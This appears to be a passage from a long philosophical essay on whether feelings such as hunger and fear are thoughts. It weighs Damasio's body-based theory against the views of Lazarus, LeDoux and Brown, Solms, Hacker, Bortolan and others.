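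Lazarus held that "emotions cannot occur without some kind of thought". In *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion*, Lazarus (1991) argued that knowing what is happening isn't enough for an emotion, because a person may not care. They must also appraise it, which means evaluating its significance for their own well-being. Appraisal doesn't have to be slow, deliberate or conscious. Lazarus accepted the evidence for a quick route from the thalamus to the amygdala that can respond to danger without the cortex, but he regarded this response as a hasty appraisal that the person can correct later.

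An experiment in Lazarus's laboratory shows that slower appraisal can reduce stress. In 1970 Carlyle Folkins told people that they would receive an electric shock after a wait of between 30 seconds and several minutes. People who had a short wait showed the most stress. Those who waited three or five minutes had time to tell themselves that an academic researcher wouldn't dare to injure them. This is good evidence that thinking can change fear, but it can't show that fear requires thinking.

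Lazarus defended that stronger claim partly by putting the burden of proof on his opponents. Cocaine seems to produce euphoria chemically, without any evaluation, but Lazarus answered that the drug may make people feel more powerful and secure, and that this appraisal may make them euphoric. He said that drug effects wouldn't count against him unless someone showed that no appraisal had taken place. It is hard to imagine how anyone could show that if an appraisal can be automatic and unconscious. Lazarus complained that psychologists tended to "overextend cognition" until it meant the same as mind, but his own use of the word comes close to this.

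In 1987, LeDoux tried to settle the dispute between Lazarus and Zajonc. According to Scherer (1993), in *Neuroscience Projections to Current Debates in Emotion Psychology*, LeDoux concluded that Lazarus was probably right that the brain always transforms a stimulus in some way before an emotion occurs, and that Zajonc was probably right that this doesn't need conscious or high-level processing. LeDoux later wrote that the brain's evaluation of a stimulus "could, if one chose, be called" cognitive. Lazarus and Zajonc could therefore agree on all the facts about the route through the amygdala and still disagree about whether it involved cognition. Scherer recommends asking instead which transformations take place and at what level, from simple links between sensation and movement to reasoning with concepts.

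Some questions in the debate have empirical answers, and not all of them favour Zajonc. Lahteenmaki and colleagues (2015) concluded that people need to be visually aware of a stimulus to classify it as pleasant or unpleasant, and that they recognise what it is before they recognise whether it is pleasant. The Replication Index blog post *Unconscious Emotions* (2021) criticises review articles for still citing the old studies as if psychologists hadn't since found that many famous results fail to replicate. The debate also matters outside psychology. According to Pineda (2012), Prinz's argument that emotions are perceptions of the body relies on Zajonc's view that emotion and cognition have separate structures in the brain.

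### Knowing that one knows

Someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still be confident that they would recognise it in a list. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. A stronger version occurs when a word is on the tip of the tongue. James described the gap left by a missing name as "intensely active", because the person immediately rejects wrong names. Wundt, quoted by Zajonc, wrote of the "affective tone of the forgotten idea".

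These feelings carry information. In a 1966 experiment, Roger Brown and David McNeill read students the definitions of rare words. Students who had a word on the tip of their tongue guessed its first letter correctly more than half the time. The feelings can also be wrong. In 1992, Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems and then decide at a glance whether they knew an answer or would have to work it out. People were more likely to think they knew the answer if they had often seen the same numbers, even when a different operation made it a problem they had never solved.

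A feeling of knowing has few of the marks of thought. People can't produce it at will, and it doesn't consist of concepts they can rearrange, though it may concern a word or a fact. But it isn't obviously about the body, since it gives a person information about their own memory. Damasio can leave it out because he doesn't use "feeling" for intuitions of this kind. Still, it shows that a state can fall outside thought in the narrow sense without being an experience of the body. Having a word on the tip of the tongue can also be frustrating, and the frustration may well involve the body, but that doesn't mean the sense of almost remembering the word is about the body.

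### Whether thinking has a feel of its own

Some philosophers hold that thinking has its own felt character. If they are right, being felt is not enough to distinguish feelings from thoughts. In a well-known example from 1994, Galen Strawson described a Frenchman and an Englishman listening to the same news in French, which only the Frenchman understands. The same sounds reach both men, but their experiences are very different. Strawson attributed the difference to the experience of understanding.

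A Frenchman and an Englishman who knows no French have different experiences when they listen to the same news in French. Sceptics think that something other than understanding explains the difference. The Frenchman hears separate words where the Englishman hears a continuous stream, and he may also picture the events, repeat phrases silently and feel alarmed by the news. A better example keeps the words the same. A person can understand "she waited by the bank" as being about a river or about money, and the two readings seem to feel different even to someone who doesn't notice any image. But a faint image of water or a cash machine is easy to miss, so imagery could still explain the difference.

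James imagined rage with its bodily feelings removed. A similar thought experiment for this dispute is to do a sum, take away the silent words, the pictured digits and the effort, and ask whether the thinking still feels like anything. People who try this give different answers, and there is no obvious way to check them. If Strawson is right, thoughts feel like something too, so having a feel can't be what distinguishes hunger from a thought. If the sceptics are right, the feel of a thought comes only from the images, inner speech and feelings that accompany it. That would make feeling easier to distinguish from thinking, but a thought without any of these would have no feel at all.

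### How people sort their own experiences

Large surveys can show whether ordinary people treat thinking and feeling as separate, though they can't settle what thinking is. *Maps of subjective feelings* (Nummenmaa, Hari and colleagues, 2018) reports online surveys with 1,026 participants. The surveys used 100 words for feelings, which according to The Psychologist came from an American Psychological Association dictionary. The words included hunger and pleasure but also mental activities such as recalling and reasoning.

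Participants rated how strongly they experienced each state in the mind and in the body, how pleasant it was and how well they could control it. They also arranged the words by similarity and marked where in the body they felt each state. The words fell mostly into five clusters:

- positive emotions, such as togetherness
- negative emotions, such as disappointment
- cognitive processes, such as thinking
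- bodily states and illnesses, such as pain and dizziness
- homeostatic states, such as hunger and breathing

Nummenmaa and colleagues split the participants in half, and the two halves produced very similar arrangements, with a correlation of 0.94. People therefore broadly agree that thinking and hunger belong to different groups. The participants also said they had less control over bodily states than over mental ones, which fits Prinz's definition.

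But the separation wasn't complete. Participants located even attention and reasoning in the body, and rated most of the 100 states as pleasant or unpleasant. States they felt more strongly in the body also tended to be more prominent in the mind. If these answers are accurate, neither valence nor bodily sensation is unique to feelings. Duncan and Barrett likewise claim that there is no thought without affect.

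The participants were judging words, though, and weren't necessarily having the experiences. Someone may mark the head for reasoning because they know the brain is there. Nummenmaa and colleagues found that the arrangement matched the meanings of the words only weakly, which makes it less likely that people were just sorting vocabulary. They had also decided beforehand to use "feeling" for any state a person can consciously report. That is close to Descartes' definition of thought, so the survey included reasoning because of how they defined "feeling", not because they had found that reasoning is one.

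The clusters also differ from Damasio's categories. He counts hunger, pain and tiredness as homeostatic feelings, but the participants put pain with the illnesses. *Discovering the sensory, emotional, and interactive experiences of a place* lists tiredness, along with disappointment, as an example from their cluster of negative emotions.

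## The argument that representing the body is already thinking

A hungry person's brain represents a body that needs food, and the person acts on this information by going to the kitchen. Someone who remembers that the fridge is empty and goes to the shop also represents something and acts on it. If the shopper is thinking, it is hard to say why the hungry person isn't. Written out in steps, the objection to Damasio is:

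1. A feeling is a mental representation of the body.
2. A mental representation that an organism uses is a cognitive state.
3. A cognitive state is a thought.
4. Therefore, a feeling is a thought.

The argument combines claims from different people. Damasio has often said that feelings represent the body. Duncan and Barrett hold that affect is a form of cognition. In *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, LeDoux and Brown (2017) come close to the step from cognition to thought, because they describe the representation that makes a feeling conscious as "thought-like".

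The conclusion follows only if "cognitive" means the same thing in the second and third premises. But the second premise is easy to accept if "cognitive" covers any use of information, and the third if it means reasoning with concepts.

### How much Damasio concedes

Damasio granted most of the argument in 1994, in *Descartes' Error*. In a passage that the philosopher Peter Hacker quotes in *The Conceptual Framework for the Investigation of Emotions*, Damasio calls feelings of emotion "just as cognitive as any other perceptual image" and just as dependent on the cerebral cortex. He adds that they give us "cognition" of our organs and muscles.

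Damasio also held that thoughts consist of images, including images of words. Otherwise, he argued, we couldn't say what we think. On this theory, feeling and thinking both consist of images. Someone planning dinner has images of food and of the words for it, and someone who feels hungry has an image of their own body.

Even if feelings and thoughts both consist of images, it doesn't follow that feelings are thoughts. Damasio could say that images become thoughts only when a person recalls, compares or arranges them. Hacker rejects the image theory and denies that thinking requires images. If he is right, feelings and thoughts have less in common than Damasio supposed, which would make it easier for Damasio to distinguish them.

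If feelings and thoughts are both images, their subject matter alone can't distinguish them. Feelings are about the body, but thoughts and even sights can be too. A person with diabetes who reads 3.4 on a glucose meter thinks that their blood sugar is low, and the same low blood sugar may be making them feel shaky. A patient who watches their own stomach on a hospital screen is seeing their body, not feeling it.

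In the passage that Hacker quotes, Damasio mentioned another difference, that images of the body give other images "a quality of goodness or badness". When someone's stomach turns at the smell of old milk, the milk itself seems bad. This difference is more promising, because the number on the meter is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. But it doesn't explain what makes the image of the body itself pleasant or unpleasant. An image of a fast heartbeat isn't bad in itself, and a runner may enjoy it. Damasio later answered that some bodily states threaten life, but the number on the meter can represent a threat to life just as well.

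### Affect as a form of cognition

Besides relying on Neisser's broad definition of cognition, Duncan and Barrett argue that affect does some of the work of seeing, speaking and remembering.

One of their examples is blindsight, which results from damage to the first area of the cortex that receives signals from the eyes. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess the colour or movement of objects there better than chance. Duncan and Barrett suggest that such vision lacks affect, which normally gives people the sense that what they see concerns them. They also describe a patient, HD, who was practically blind from age three until surgeons removed her cataracts at 27. She could then avoid kerbs and grasp objects but reported no conscious visual experience. She eventually went back to wearing dark glasses.

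HD's case has a simpler explanation. Her visual cortex had gone without normal signals for more than twenty years, so it may have been unable to produce conscious sight whether or not affect reached it. Capgras syndrome is a better example. People with this syndrome recognise their relatives' faces but believe that impostors have replaced them. They also lack the slight sweating that familiar faces normally cause. Duncan and Barrett infer that the patients' vision has lost its affective meaning, and that this loss leads to the belief in impostors.

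Affect also seems to be involved in language. Reprimands such as "Shame on you" make bilingual people sweat more in their first language than in their second. In studies by the psychologist Charles Osgood, people rated words on scales such as hard to soft and ugly to beautiful. Nearly 45 percent of the variation in the ratings reflected how positive or negative the words were. People also have more vivid and confident memories of events that stirred strong affect, though these memories are not always more accurate.

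These findings suggest that affect influences cognition, but something can influence cognition without being a form of it. Alcohol, for example, changes how people see, speak and remember. Duncan and Barrett could answer that affect, unlike alcohol, carries information about how well or badly things are going for the person. That is a good answer, but it relies on Neisser's definition rather than on the evidence from patients.

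They attribute the apparent difference between thoughts and feelings to attention. A person drinking juice notices that it makes them feel good if affect is in the foreground, but if affect is in the background, the juice just seems delicious. *Using the theory of constructed emotion to inform the study of cognition-emotion* develops this idea. People constantly receive input from their surroundings, signals from their bodies and reminders of past experience, and whichever is in the foreground determines whether they experience a thought, an emotion or a memory.

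This argument works well for mild feelings. A person who thinks "that pizza looks good" may be in nearly the same state as one who notices that they are hungry. It works less well for strong feelings. A toothache makes it harder to do the arithmetic on a tax return, as if the pain and the arithmetic were competing. Duncan and Barrett themselves say that psychologists still have to explain why people experience thoughts and feelings as different. They call thinking and feeling "two sides of the same coin", which is a weaker claim than saying that a feeling is a thought.

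### Feelings as higher-order representations

LeDoux and Brown start from higher-order theories of consciousness. According to these theories, a person consciously sees a strawberry only if the brain represents the strawberry in the visual cortex and also represents that representation. LeDoux and Brown think the same cortical network forms this second representation for both emotions and sights, and that only the information it receives differs. The network includes parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex and the insula.

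They use "fear" for the conscious feeling that someone has when in danger, so their "emotion" is close to Damasio's "feeling". When a person sees a snake at their feet, they propose, the following happens:

1. The visual cortex represents the snake. At the same time, circuits around the amygdala make the person freeze and speed up the heart.
2. Working memory, which holds information in mind for a short time, combines the representation of the snake with knowledge about snakes, information about the person themselves and signals of arousal from the brain and body. It also draws on what the person has learned about fear since childhood. The result is still unconscious.
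3. The brain forms a further, "thought-like" representation of this result. To have that representation is to feel afraid.

LeDoux and Brown say that fear requires information about the self. Without it, somebody could be aware of a dangerous situation but not be afraid. Signals from the body usually contribute to fear, but they aren't required. A person can dread the meaninglessness of life, for example, without any bodily upheaval.

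LeDoux and Brown cite several findings as evidence that the amygdala's circuits don't produce the feeling of fear. People's reports of how afraid they are correlate only weakly with their behaviour and bodily responses. Threatening pictures shown too briefly for people to notice activate the amygdala and affect the body, but people report no fear, even when asked to introspect carefully. People with blindsight respond similarly to threats they can't consciously see. Amygdala damage disrupts bodily responses to threats without eliminating fear, as in the women who panicked when they inhaled carbon dioxide.

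Damasio can accept all of this, since he also separates the circuits that trigger an emotion from those involved in feeling it. But he thinks that maps of the body in the brainstem can give rise to simple feelings. LeDoux and Brown accept that these maps exist but think they are unconscious until the cortical network represents them. They point out that people whose bodies send the brain weaker signals mostly report weaker feelings rather than none. This fits their view that the body adjusts a feeling without creating it, but it also fits Damasio's, because none of these people has lost every signal from the body.

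LeDoux and Brown's most direct evidence for higher-order representations comes from vision. In a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, people with severe damage to the visual cortex have vivid hallucinations. If these people have few or no ordinary visual representations, something at a higher level must explain why their experience is so rich. But such hallucinations are very different from hunger, and LeDoux and Brown acknowledge that their conclusions about fear may not apply equally to all emotions.

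LeDoux had earlier drawn on his work with patients whose surgeons had cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. In Nautilus' *Feelings*, he describes showing a snow scene to a patient's right hemisphere and a chicken claw to the left, which controls speech. The patient's left hand picked out a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The experiment shows how readily people invent explanations for actions whose causes they don't know, but not that interpreting a bodily state makes someone feel it.

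LeDoux and Brown's theory has met several objections. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* notes that researchers still dispute how consistently prefrontal cortex activity accompanies consciousness, and that critics find it implausible to deny consciousness to many or all animals. LeDoux and Brown do accept that other animals might be aware of danger, but not that they feel fear, because they doubt that animals represent themselves in the way fear requires. A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* replies that this goes too far, because Panksepp found that the emotional circuits of mammals are so similar. But similar circuits can show that a rat feels fear only if those circuits produce feelings in people, which LeDoux and Brown deny.

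*Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026) lists twelve lines of evidence that affect arises below the cortex. They include the emotional behaviour of newborn babies, seizures that make people laugh or cry, and pseudobulbar affect, in which brain damage causes uncontrollable laughing or crying. The last two are weak evidence about feelings, because people with these conditions often don't feel amused or sad when they laugh or cry. These cases show that the brain can produce emotional behaviour without the matching feeling, as LeDoux and Brown would expect.

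Babies are a harder case for the theory. A newborn who cries for milk has no learned idea of hunger and probably very little idea of itself. Either it doesn't feel hungry, or feeling hungry requires much less than feeling afraid does. If feeling hungry requires only a simple representation of a bodily state, there is little reason to call that representation a thought.

### Feelings as predictions about the body

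According to another group of theories, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the body and compares its predictions with the signals that arrive. Anil Seth has proposed that emotional feelings are the brain's best guesses about what is causing these signals. In the simplest mathematical version, the brain revises its estimate like this:

new estimate = prediction + weight × (signal − prediction)

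The weight lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how reliable the signal is. If the brain predicts a heart rate of 70 beats per minute and receives a signal corresponding to 100, the new estimate is 85 with a weight of 0.5 and 97 with a weight of 0.9. The brain can also reduce the mismatch by changing the body, in this case by slowing the heart.

Fermin, Friston and Yamawaki (2022), in *An insula hierarchical network architecture for active interoceptive inference*, ask why the cortex represents the organs when the brainstem and other deep structures can make every adjustment needed for survival. They suggest that the insula builds a more flexible model on top of the simpler ones. This model predicts what the lower levels will register and prepares the body for what the person will do next, for instance by raising blood pressure for the waking day. In their theory, feelings are these higher-level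 representations.

Their evidence is mostly anatomical. The insula has three regions with different layers of cells, and the connections between them suggest a hierarchy like the one in the visual system. Each region also has its own connections to the prefrontal cortex and to the striatum, a deep structure that helps to select actions. When surgeons electrically stimulate different parts of the insula, patients report different sensations, such as pain, warmth and taste. This supports the idea that the insula maps the body, but it is much weaker evidence that the maps are predictions or that predictions are feelings. Feelings also probably don't have to be in the insula, since the patients who lost it on both sides kept their feelings, though other regions might make similar predictions.

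Some everyday feelings look like predictions. People get hungry at their usual mealtimes even though their blood sugar is normal. Thirst usually fades soon after a drink, before most of the water has reached the blood. The cyclists who heard a falsely fast heartbeat rated their effort as greater, as one would expect if the brain combines several sources of information into one estimate. However, simple learned associations could explain the mealtime hunger equally well.

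People who hold these theories often describe the brain's predictions as "beliefs" and "inferences", but they use these words in a technical sense. A belief is a probability that some part of the brain assigns to a possible cause of its signals, and the person doesn't have to be able to state it or reason from it. Fermin and colleagues compare the regulation of the organs to the control of movement, where reflexes correct errors. If making and correcting predictions were enough for thinking, then adjusting one's heart rate in deep sleep would be thinking.

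### Where the argument can fail

Damasio would need the strong version of his hybrid model to reject the claim that a feeling represents the body. In that version, body and nerves merge so completely that nothing represents anything. Phantom pain makes this hard to believe, and Singer and Damasio don't hold it consistently. After describing the feeling mind, they call perception and reasoning "the remainder of the representational processes", so they evidently count feelings as representational too.

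They have another possible reply, because they write that feelings "arise from" the brain's representation of the body, and smoke arises from a fire without being a fire. If a feeling is only a product of the representation, it may have different properties, so the representation could be thinking even if the feeling isn't. But then Damasio can't explain what a feeling is by describing body maps. He also wrote with Gil Carvalho that feelings themselves represent bodily states, so he can't consistently give this reply.

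Hacker offers a more radical reason to reject the claim. He says that feeling an object's heat with one's hand is perception, which can be correct or incorrect, but that feeling a pain is just having it. On his view, sensations such as pains and tickles are therefore not cognitive. This fits how people talk about how much something hurts, but it fits less well with pain that seems to be in a missing foot, since the patient who feels it there can at least be wrong about the foot.

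The second premise is true by definition if "cognitive" has Neisser's meaning. With a narrower meaning, it is doubtful because hunger both informs a person and motivates them to eat, and motivating someone isn't the same as informing them. Hunger may be partly like the command "Shut the window", which has content but doesn't describe the window. If so, calling hunger cognitive leaves out the part that gets people to eat. The part that informs would still be cognitive, so this shows only that hunger is not purely cognitive.

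The step from cognition to thought is the weakest in the argument, because perception seems to be cognitive without being a form of thought. People can distinguish many more shades of blue than they have words or lasting ideas for. Gareth Evans concluded that the content of an experience can be finer than a person's concepts. John McDowell replied that someone looking at a shade can always think of it as "that shade", and so has a concept for it. But the person has to see the shade before they can pick it out as "that shade", so seeing it doesn't seem to depend on the concept.

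The same is true of hunger. A person can tell they are slightly hungrier than they were ten minutes ago without having a concept for either degree of hunger. They could think "this hungry", but only because they already feel the hunger. So even if a feeling is a cognitive representation of the body, it doesn't have to be a thought in the narrow sense.

This answer separates feeling from reasoning by classing feeling with seeing and hearing, as Damasio did in 1994. But he has since argued that feeling also differs in kind from perception, and rejecting the third premise does not support that claim.

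### What turns a body map into a feeling

People don't feel a slight fall in blood sugar, but a larger one may make them shaky and anxious. The brain represents the state of the body in both cases, so a feeling must involve something that the unfelt representation lacks. That could be more representation or something else, and either answer is a problem for Damasio's theory.

Damasio's 1999 theory relied on more representation, with the brain forming further maps of how an object was changing the body. LeDoux and Brown also appeal to further representation. If this is right, feelings consist only of representations that the organism uses, which strengthens the case for calling them cognitive. A review of LeDoux's book *The Four Realms of Existence: A New Theory of Being Human* raises this problem for LeDoux, who treats consciousness as a separate realm from cognition. The reviewer asks why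 consciousness isn't simply more cognition if it only represents mental contents a second time.

It is also unclear why an additional representation should produce a feeling if the earlier one did not. In LeDoux and Brown's theory, the combined representation of the snake, the self and the body is still unconscious. The next representation produces the feeling, although the person isn't conscious of that one either. LeDoux and Brown can say that having this kind of representation is having an experience. But somebody who doubts that a body map can be a feeling will probably also doubt that a representation of a body map can be one.

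Damasio's newer work suggests that a feeling also requires the mixing of body and nerves. This would block the argument, because a feeling would then be more than a representation. But the vagus nerve mixes with the body all the time and most of its signals go unfelt, so mixing alone isn't enough to produce a feeling. Whatever Damasio adds must also be specific to feelings. The belief that a shop closes at six can stay unconscious all day and become conscious at ten to six, so thoughts also need something to make them conscious. If the same thing makes both hunger and that belief conscious, it can't be what distinguishes them.

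Damasio could try to avoid the choice by saying that a map becomes a feeling when the bodily change is strong enough, as he suggested in 2013. The map would then have more influence on attention, memory and planning, without needing new content or a special ingredient. This fits the case of blood sugar well. But a state that is available for planning is closer to thought than one that only adjusts hormones, so this explanation makes feeling less distinct from thinking than Damasio wants.

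### Solms's reply

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who agrees with Damasio that consciousness begins with feeling, thinks that such problems come from starting with the wrong kind of mental process. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, he points out that people can perceive, learn and remember without being aware of it. But "who ever heard of an unconscious feeling", he asks. If perception can always happen without being felt, and feeling cannot, then feeling cannot be another cognitive process.

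Solms accepts that some bodily regulation, such as that of blood pressure, happens without feeling. He thinks an animal needs feelings when its automatic responses aren't enough and it has to choose what to do in a situation it couldn't predict. Moving away from balance then feels bad and returning to it feels good. He argues that feelings arise in the upper brainstem and nearby structures. Part of his evidence is that patients described strong feelings when surgeons stimulated these areas, and that drugs for mood and anxiety act on chemicals released by brainstem cells. LeDoux and Brown answer that stimulating one place can produce a feeling somewhere else in the brain, and that patients' descriptions are often vague. Neither the stimulation nor the drug evidence can rule out that the feelings arose in the cortex, because the patients' cortex was working.

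A more basic problem is that Solms compares perception in general, which can be conscious or unconscious, with feelings, which are conscious by definition. A fairer comparison would pair conscious sight with felt hunger, and unconscious visual processing with the unconscious regulation of energy. The two cases then look the same, because nobody can consciously see red without experiencing anything or be hungry in the felt sense without feeling it, but the brain can process both light and blood sugar unconsciously. English uses "perception" for both conscious and unconscious visual processes, but has no equally common word that covers both conscious and unconscious bodily ones.

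Affect may even go unnoticed. Duncan and Barrett describe an experiment by Piotr Winkielman and colleagues in which thirsty people saw smiling or frowning faces too briefly to be aware of them. Those who had seen smiles drank more of a fruit-flavoured drink and were willing to pay more for it, but they reported no change in how they felt. If the faces changed their affect, the change guided their behaviour without their noticing. Duncan and Barrett think the affect was still experienced, but in the background. The people may also have felt a change too slight to report, or the faces may have influenced their choices without involving affect. So the experiment doesn't refute Solms, but it shows how hard it would be to confirm that affect is always felt.

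Solms also admits that unconscious "feelings" could conceivably do the same job if evolution had found another way. He compares this to walking, since some animals move on legs although moving doesn't require them. The comparison is helpful up to a point, because we can understand how legs work even if they aren't the only way to move. But an engineer can explain exactly how a leg moves a body forward, while nobody can yet explain how registering a need becomes a feeling.

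Even if every feeling is conscious, feelings could still be cognitive. LeDoux and Brown agree with Solms that there are no unconscious emotions in their sense. They write, "If you are not aware that you are afraid, you are not afraid." Yet they conclude that fear is cognitive, because they think being conscious of anything depends on cognition. Solms describes feelings as registering how far the body has departed from the state it needs, so that the organism can choose what to do. A state that does this represents the body and guides behaviour, which is all the argument's first two premises require.

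### Which conclusion survives

Whether the argument succeeds depends on what "thought" means. The table compares felt hunger with consciously seeing a bear and with an unfelt body map, such as the one that helps correct a slight fall in blood sugar.

| Sense of "thought" | Felt hunger | Unfelt body map | Seeing a bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything a person is conscious of | A thought | Not a thought | A thought |
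| Any use of information | A thought | A thought | A thought |
| Anything that a thought-like representation makes conscious | A thought, if LeDoux and Brown are right | Not a thought | A thought, if they are right |
| A state built from concepts | Not a thought | Not a thought | Not a thought, though judging that it is a bear is one |

The conclusion is true in Descartes's sense of "thinking", but the premises about representation are unnecessary, because a feeling that represented nothing would also be a thought.

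If any use of information counts as thought, and feelings represent the body, then feelings are thoughts. But by the same argument, so is the brain's unfelt map of the body. Anyone who uses the word this way still needs another word for the difference between being hungry and merely having a brain that regulates blood sugar.

The higher-order version of the argument would be the most damaging to Damasio's theory, because it would make every feeling depend on something like a thought. But it relies on a disputed theory that has better support for fear than for hunger or pain. If "thinking" is meant in the narrow sense, the argument fails for hunger and pain, because a state can represent the body and guide behaviour without being built from concepts.

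Hunger and seeing a bear get the same answer in every row of the table, so the argument gives no more reason to call hunger a thought than to call seeing a bear a thought. The argument fails when "thinking" is meant in the narrow sense, but that doesn't show that feeling differs from perception, and Damasio needs other evidence for that difference.

Fear of a burglar is harder to classify. If the thought of a burglar is part of the feeling, as Damasio's 1994 definition implies, the fear is partly a thought even in the narrow sense. If the thought only sets off the fear, the feeling may be no more a thought than hunger is, but then it is unclear what makes it a fear of burglars.

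## Whether emotional feelings are about the body or the world

A woman hears a noise downstairs at night and is afraid of a burglar. Her heart is racing, but she isn't afraid of that and may not even notice it. If her fear is an experience of her own body, as Damasio thinks, it seems to be about the wrong thing. Hunger doesn't raise this difficulty, because it obviously has to do with the body.

People are angry at someone or afraid of something, but the comfort of a warm bath and the ache of sore muscles aren't directed at anything in that way. In *Cognitivism in the Theory of Emotions*, the philosopher John Deigh describes this as an objection to all theories that centre on feelings.

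Damasio tries to explain why fear doesn't seem to be about the body. In a passage from *The Feeling of What Happens*, quoted in The Marginalian (2016), he says that people sometimes use their minds to hide part of themselves from another part. Otherwise, he writes, "we would easily know that emotions and feelings are tangibly about the body". This might explain why the woman overlooks her pulse, but not how her fear comes to be about a burglar.

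### Causes and objects

A noise frightened the woman, but she is afraid of a burglar. The noise caused her fear, and the burglar is its object. Hacker, who uses almost the same example, points out that cause and object can't always be the same. People fear tomorrow's exam, and some fear ghosts, but something that hasn't happened yet or doesn't exist can't cause anything. An object can also be a fact. PhilPapers' *Objects and Contents of Emotions* gives the example of relief that there is milk in the fridge.

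Anthony Kenny drew this distinction in his 1963 book *Action, Emotion and Will*, where "emotion" means the whole experience. He also held that an emotion's formal object, such as danger for fear or loss for grief, limits what the emotion can be about. People can fear only what they take to be dangerous in some way. Metapsychology's review of the book describes a lottery winner who says her windfall makes her sad. We want an explanation, and learning that she has joined a cult that considers wealth hateful helps explain her sadness. If she had said she had a headache, we wouldn't need to know how she regarded the money.

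Kenny offered a test for telling the object of an emotion from its cause. Suppose somebody says that a man is melancholy because of his liver trouble. The liver trouble is the object of his melancholy if he must know or believe he has it for the statement to be true. Otherwise, it is the cause.

Ellis (1970), in *Causes and Objects of Emotions*, argues that the test doesn't always work. He imagines the leader of a country at war who hears that incompetent generals have lost another position. The leader broods for hours and then flies into a rage at a nearby secretary. The generals' incompetence caused the rage, but only because the leader believed in it, so by Kenny's test it should be the object. Yet the leader is angry with the secretary. Ellis adds that if the leader had shouted at the secretary immediately, we might have no way of deciding whom he was angry with. He concludes that no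 strict test exists, although we can often tell cause and object apart. We can do so in the burglar case, which is enough to raise a problem for Damasio.

### Hacker's case against Damasio

In 1994 Damasio wrote that feelings are "first and foremost about the body". Hacker replies that feelings of emotion "are not about the body at all". He gives several arguments, some of which are stronger than others against Damasio's theory of feeling.

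Hacker's most important argument is about the objects of emotions. He says the woman's fear of a burglar isn't a response to her pulse, whether or not she notices it. A blush is one of shame, rather than embarrassment or love, because of the circumstances and what the person is ashamed of. Hacker also argues that if fear were connected to its object only by being caused by it, the woman would have to guess what she was afraid of, as a doctor guesses what is causing a rash. Damasio can reply that her brain makes the connection without guessing. But he still has to explain how it connects her fear to the burglar and not the noise.

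Hacker's argument about justification also applies to the theory of feeling. A person can have good reason to feel proud or ashamed, and we sometimes tell people that they ought to be ashamed. A fast heartbeat can be explained but not justified. The experience of a fast heartbeat can't be justified either, so if fear can be reasonable, it must involve more than that experience.

Jenefer Robinson suggests an answer in *Thinking about Feeling* (2004), a collection edited by Robert Solomon. She says that people who argue about whether someone's anger is justified are arguing about a judgment, such as "he insulted me". The quick reaction "I don't like this!" can't be justified or unjustified. This is plausible for the frightened woman, whose heart keeps pounding after she finds the cat. But it defends Damasio's theory only by separating the part of fear that can be justified or unjustified from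 the bodily feeling.

Some emotions seem to involve no distinctive bodily change. People can fear that inflation will rise without breaking into a sweat, love a painting for years, or stay grateful all their lives for a favour done in their youth. Hacker calls such lasting states emotional attitudes, as opposed to "perturbations" like trembling with fear. He says the strength of a fear of heights may show in how far someone goes to avoid them, not in how fast their heart beats on a cliff. These examples are a good reason not to equate emotions in the ordinary sense with bodily changes. They are a weaker objection to Damasio's theory of feeling, because people can have an emotional attitude without feeling it, as a grateful person does when asleep. The calm fear of inflation is harder for Damasio to explain if the person feels it at the time. He could reply that the bodily change is very slight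 or that the brain simulates it, though the difficulty of disproving this is a weakness of the reply.

Hacker's other arguments are mostly about words. He says having an emotion is no different from feeling it, just as being in pain is no different from feeling pain. He also says children learn the word "afraid" by learning what is dangerous, whereas if Damasio were right they would learn it as the name of a bodily condition, like "seasickness". Both points are fair as descriptions of English. But Damasio uses "emotion" for the bodily response alone, and a racing heart is clearly different from the experience of one. Hausen (2009), in *Wittgenstein's Investigations and Damasio's Explanations*, notes that even Ludwig Wittgenstein, who studied psychological words through their everyday use, allowed people to give a word an exact new definition.

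Hacker's claim that thinking needs no images counts against Damasio's theory of thought. Hacker also points out that people can count imaginary sheep to stop themselves thinking, so having images isn't enough for thinking either. Damasio could keep his account of feeling by saying that the thought of a burglar, with or without an image, sets off the fear.

Hacker also argues that people can learn about their emotions from their bodies, whereas Damasio thinks they learn about their bodies from their emotional feelings. A blush may make someone realise that they are ashamed of having lied, but it doesn't teach them about the arteries in their face. Someone's tears may show them how much they loved a person who has died. These examples are convincing, but they don't exclude Damasio's view, because a person who learns from a hot face that they are ashamed has first felt that their face is hot.

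The same reversal leads Hacker to reject somatic markers. People who are indignant at an injustice know that it is unjust because it violates someone's rights, not because they flush. He suggests that Damasio's patients may have lost some of their ability to care about their goals, which would affect both their emotions and their decisions. This fits the patients who knew which decks were bad and still drew from them, and it doesn't require that people learn what is good or bad from their bodies.

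### Bortolan's objections from experience

Bortolan, in *A Phenomenological Discussion of Antonio Damasio's Theory of Emotions*, begins with what it is like to have a feeling. She argues that someone who admires or despises another person experiences a quality of that person, not just a change in their own body. Fear of a fierce dog is how we experience the dog's fierceness, not a bodily sensation added to a neutral view of the dog.

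She also questions whether people usually experience the body as an object. They can attend to a pounding heart, but they are usually aware of the body only in the background, as the subject having the experience. Similarly, someone who runs a finger along a table has sensations in the finger but notices the table. If emotional feelings work like this, a feeling could be bodily and still be about the world. That would count against Damasio's description of what feelings are about, but not against his claim that they depend on the body.

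Bortolan's strongest objection is to Damasio's account of value. In his theory, learned emotions get their triggers by association with innate ones, so their value ultimately comes from what is good or bad for the organism. Bortolan replies that people admire or blame things for moral and aesthetic qualities that have nothing to do with the body's balance. For example, a clerk might admire a colleague's honesty in reporting a fraud, even though the report will close the firm and put the clerk out of work. Damasio may be able to explain why people evolved the capacity for admiration, but that wouldn't make the clerk's admiration a concern with his own survival.

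Bortolan's point about education is less convincing. People learn to overcome fears and to become indignant at things that once didn't bother them, and she thinks Damasio makes feelings too passive to account for this. Damasio does accept that people can learn new triggers through experience and thought. She answers that in his account only the thinking matures, whereas feelings themselves can become more fitting. It isn't clear what evidence would show which description is right when a child learns to feel sorry for a classmate.

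Bortolan and Hacker both reject Damasio's view that feelings are private and that others can observe only the body. They say we can see shame in a blush and hear grief in a voice. Even if they are right about how we recognise other people's feelings, that doesn't settle what those feelings are about.

### Damasio's reply: two images side by side

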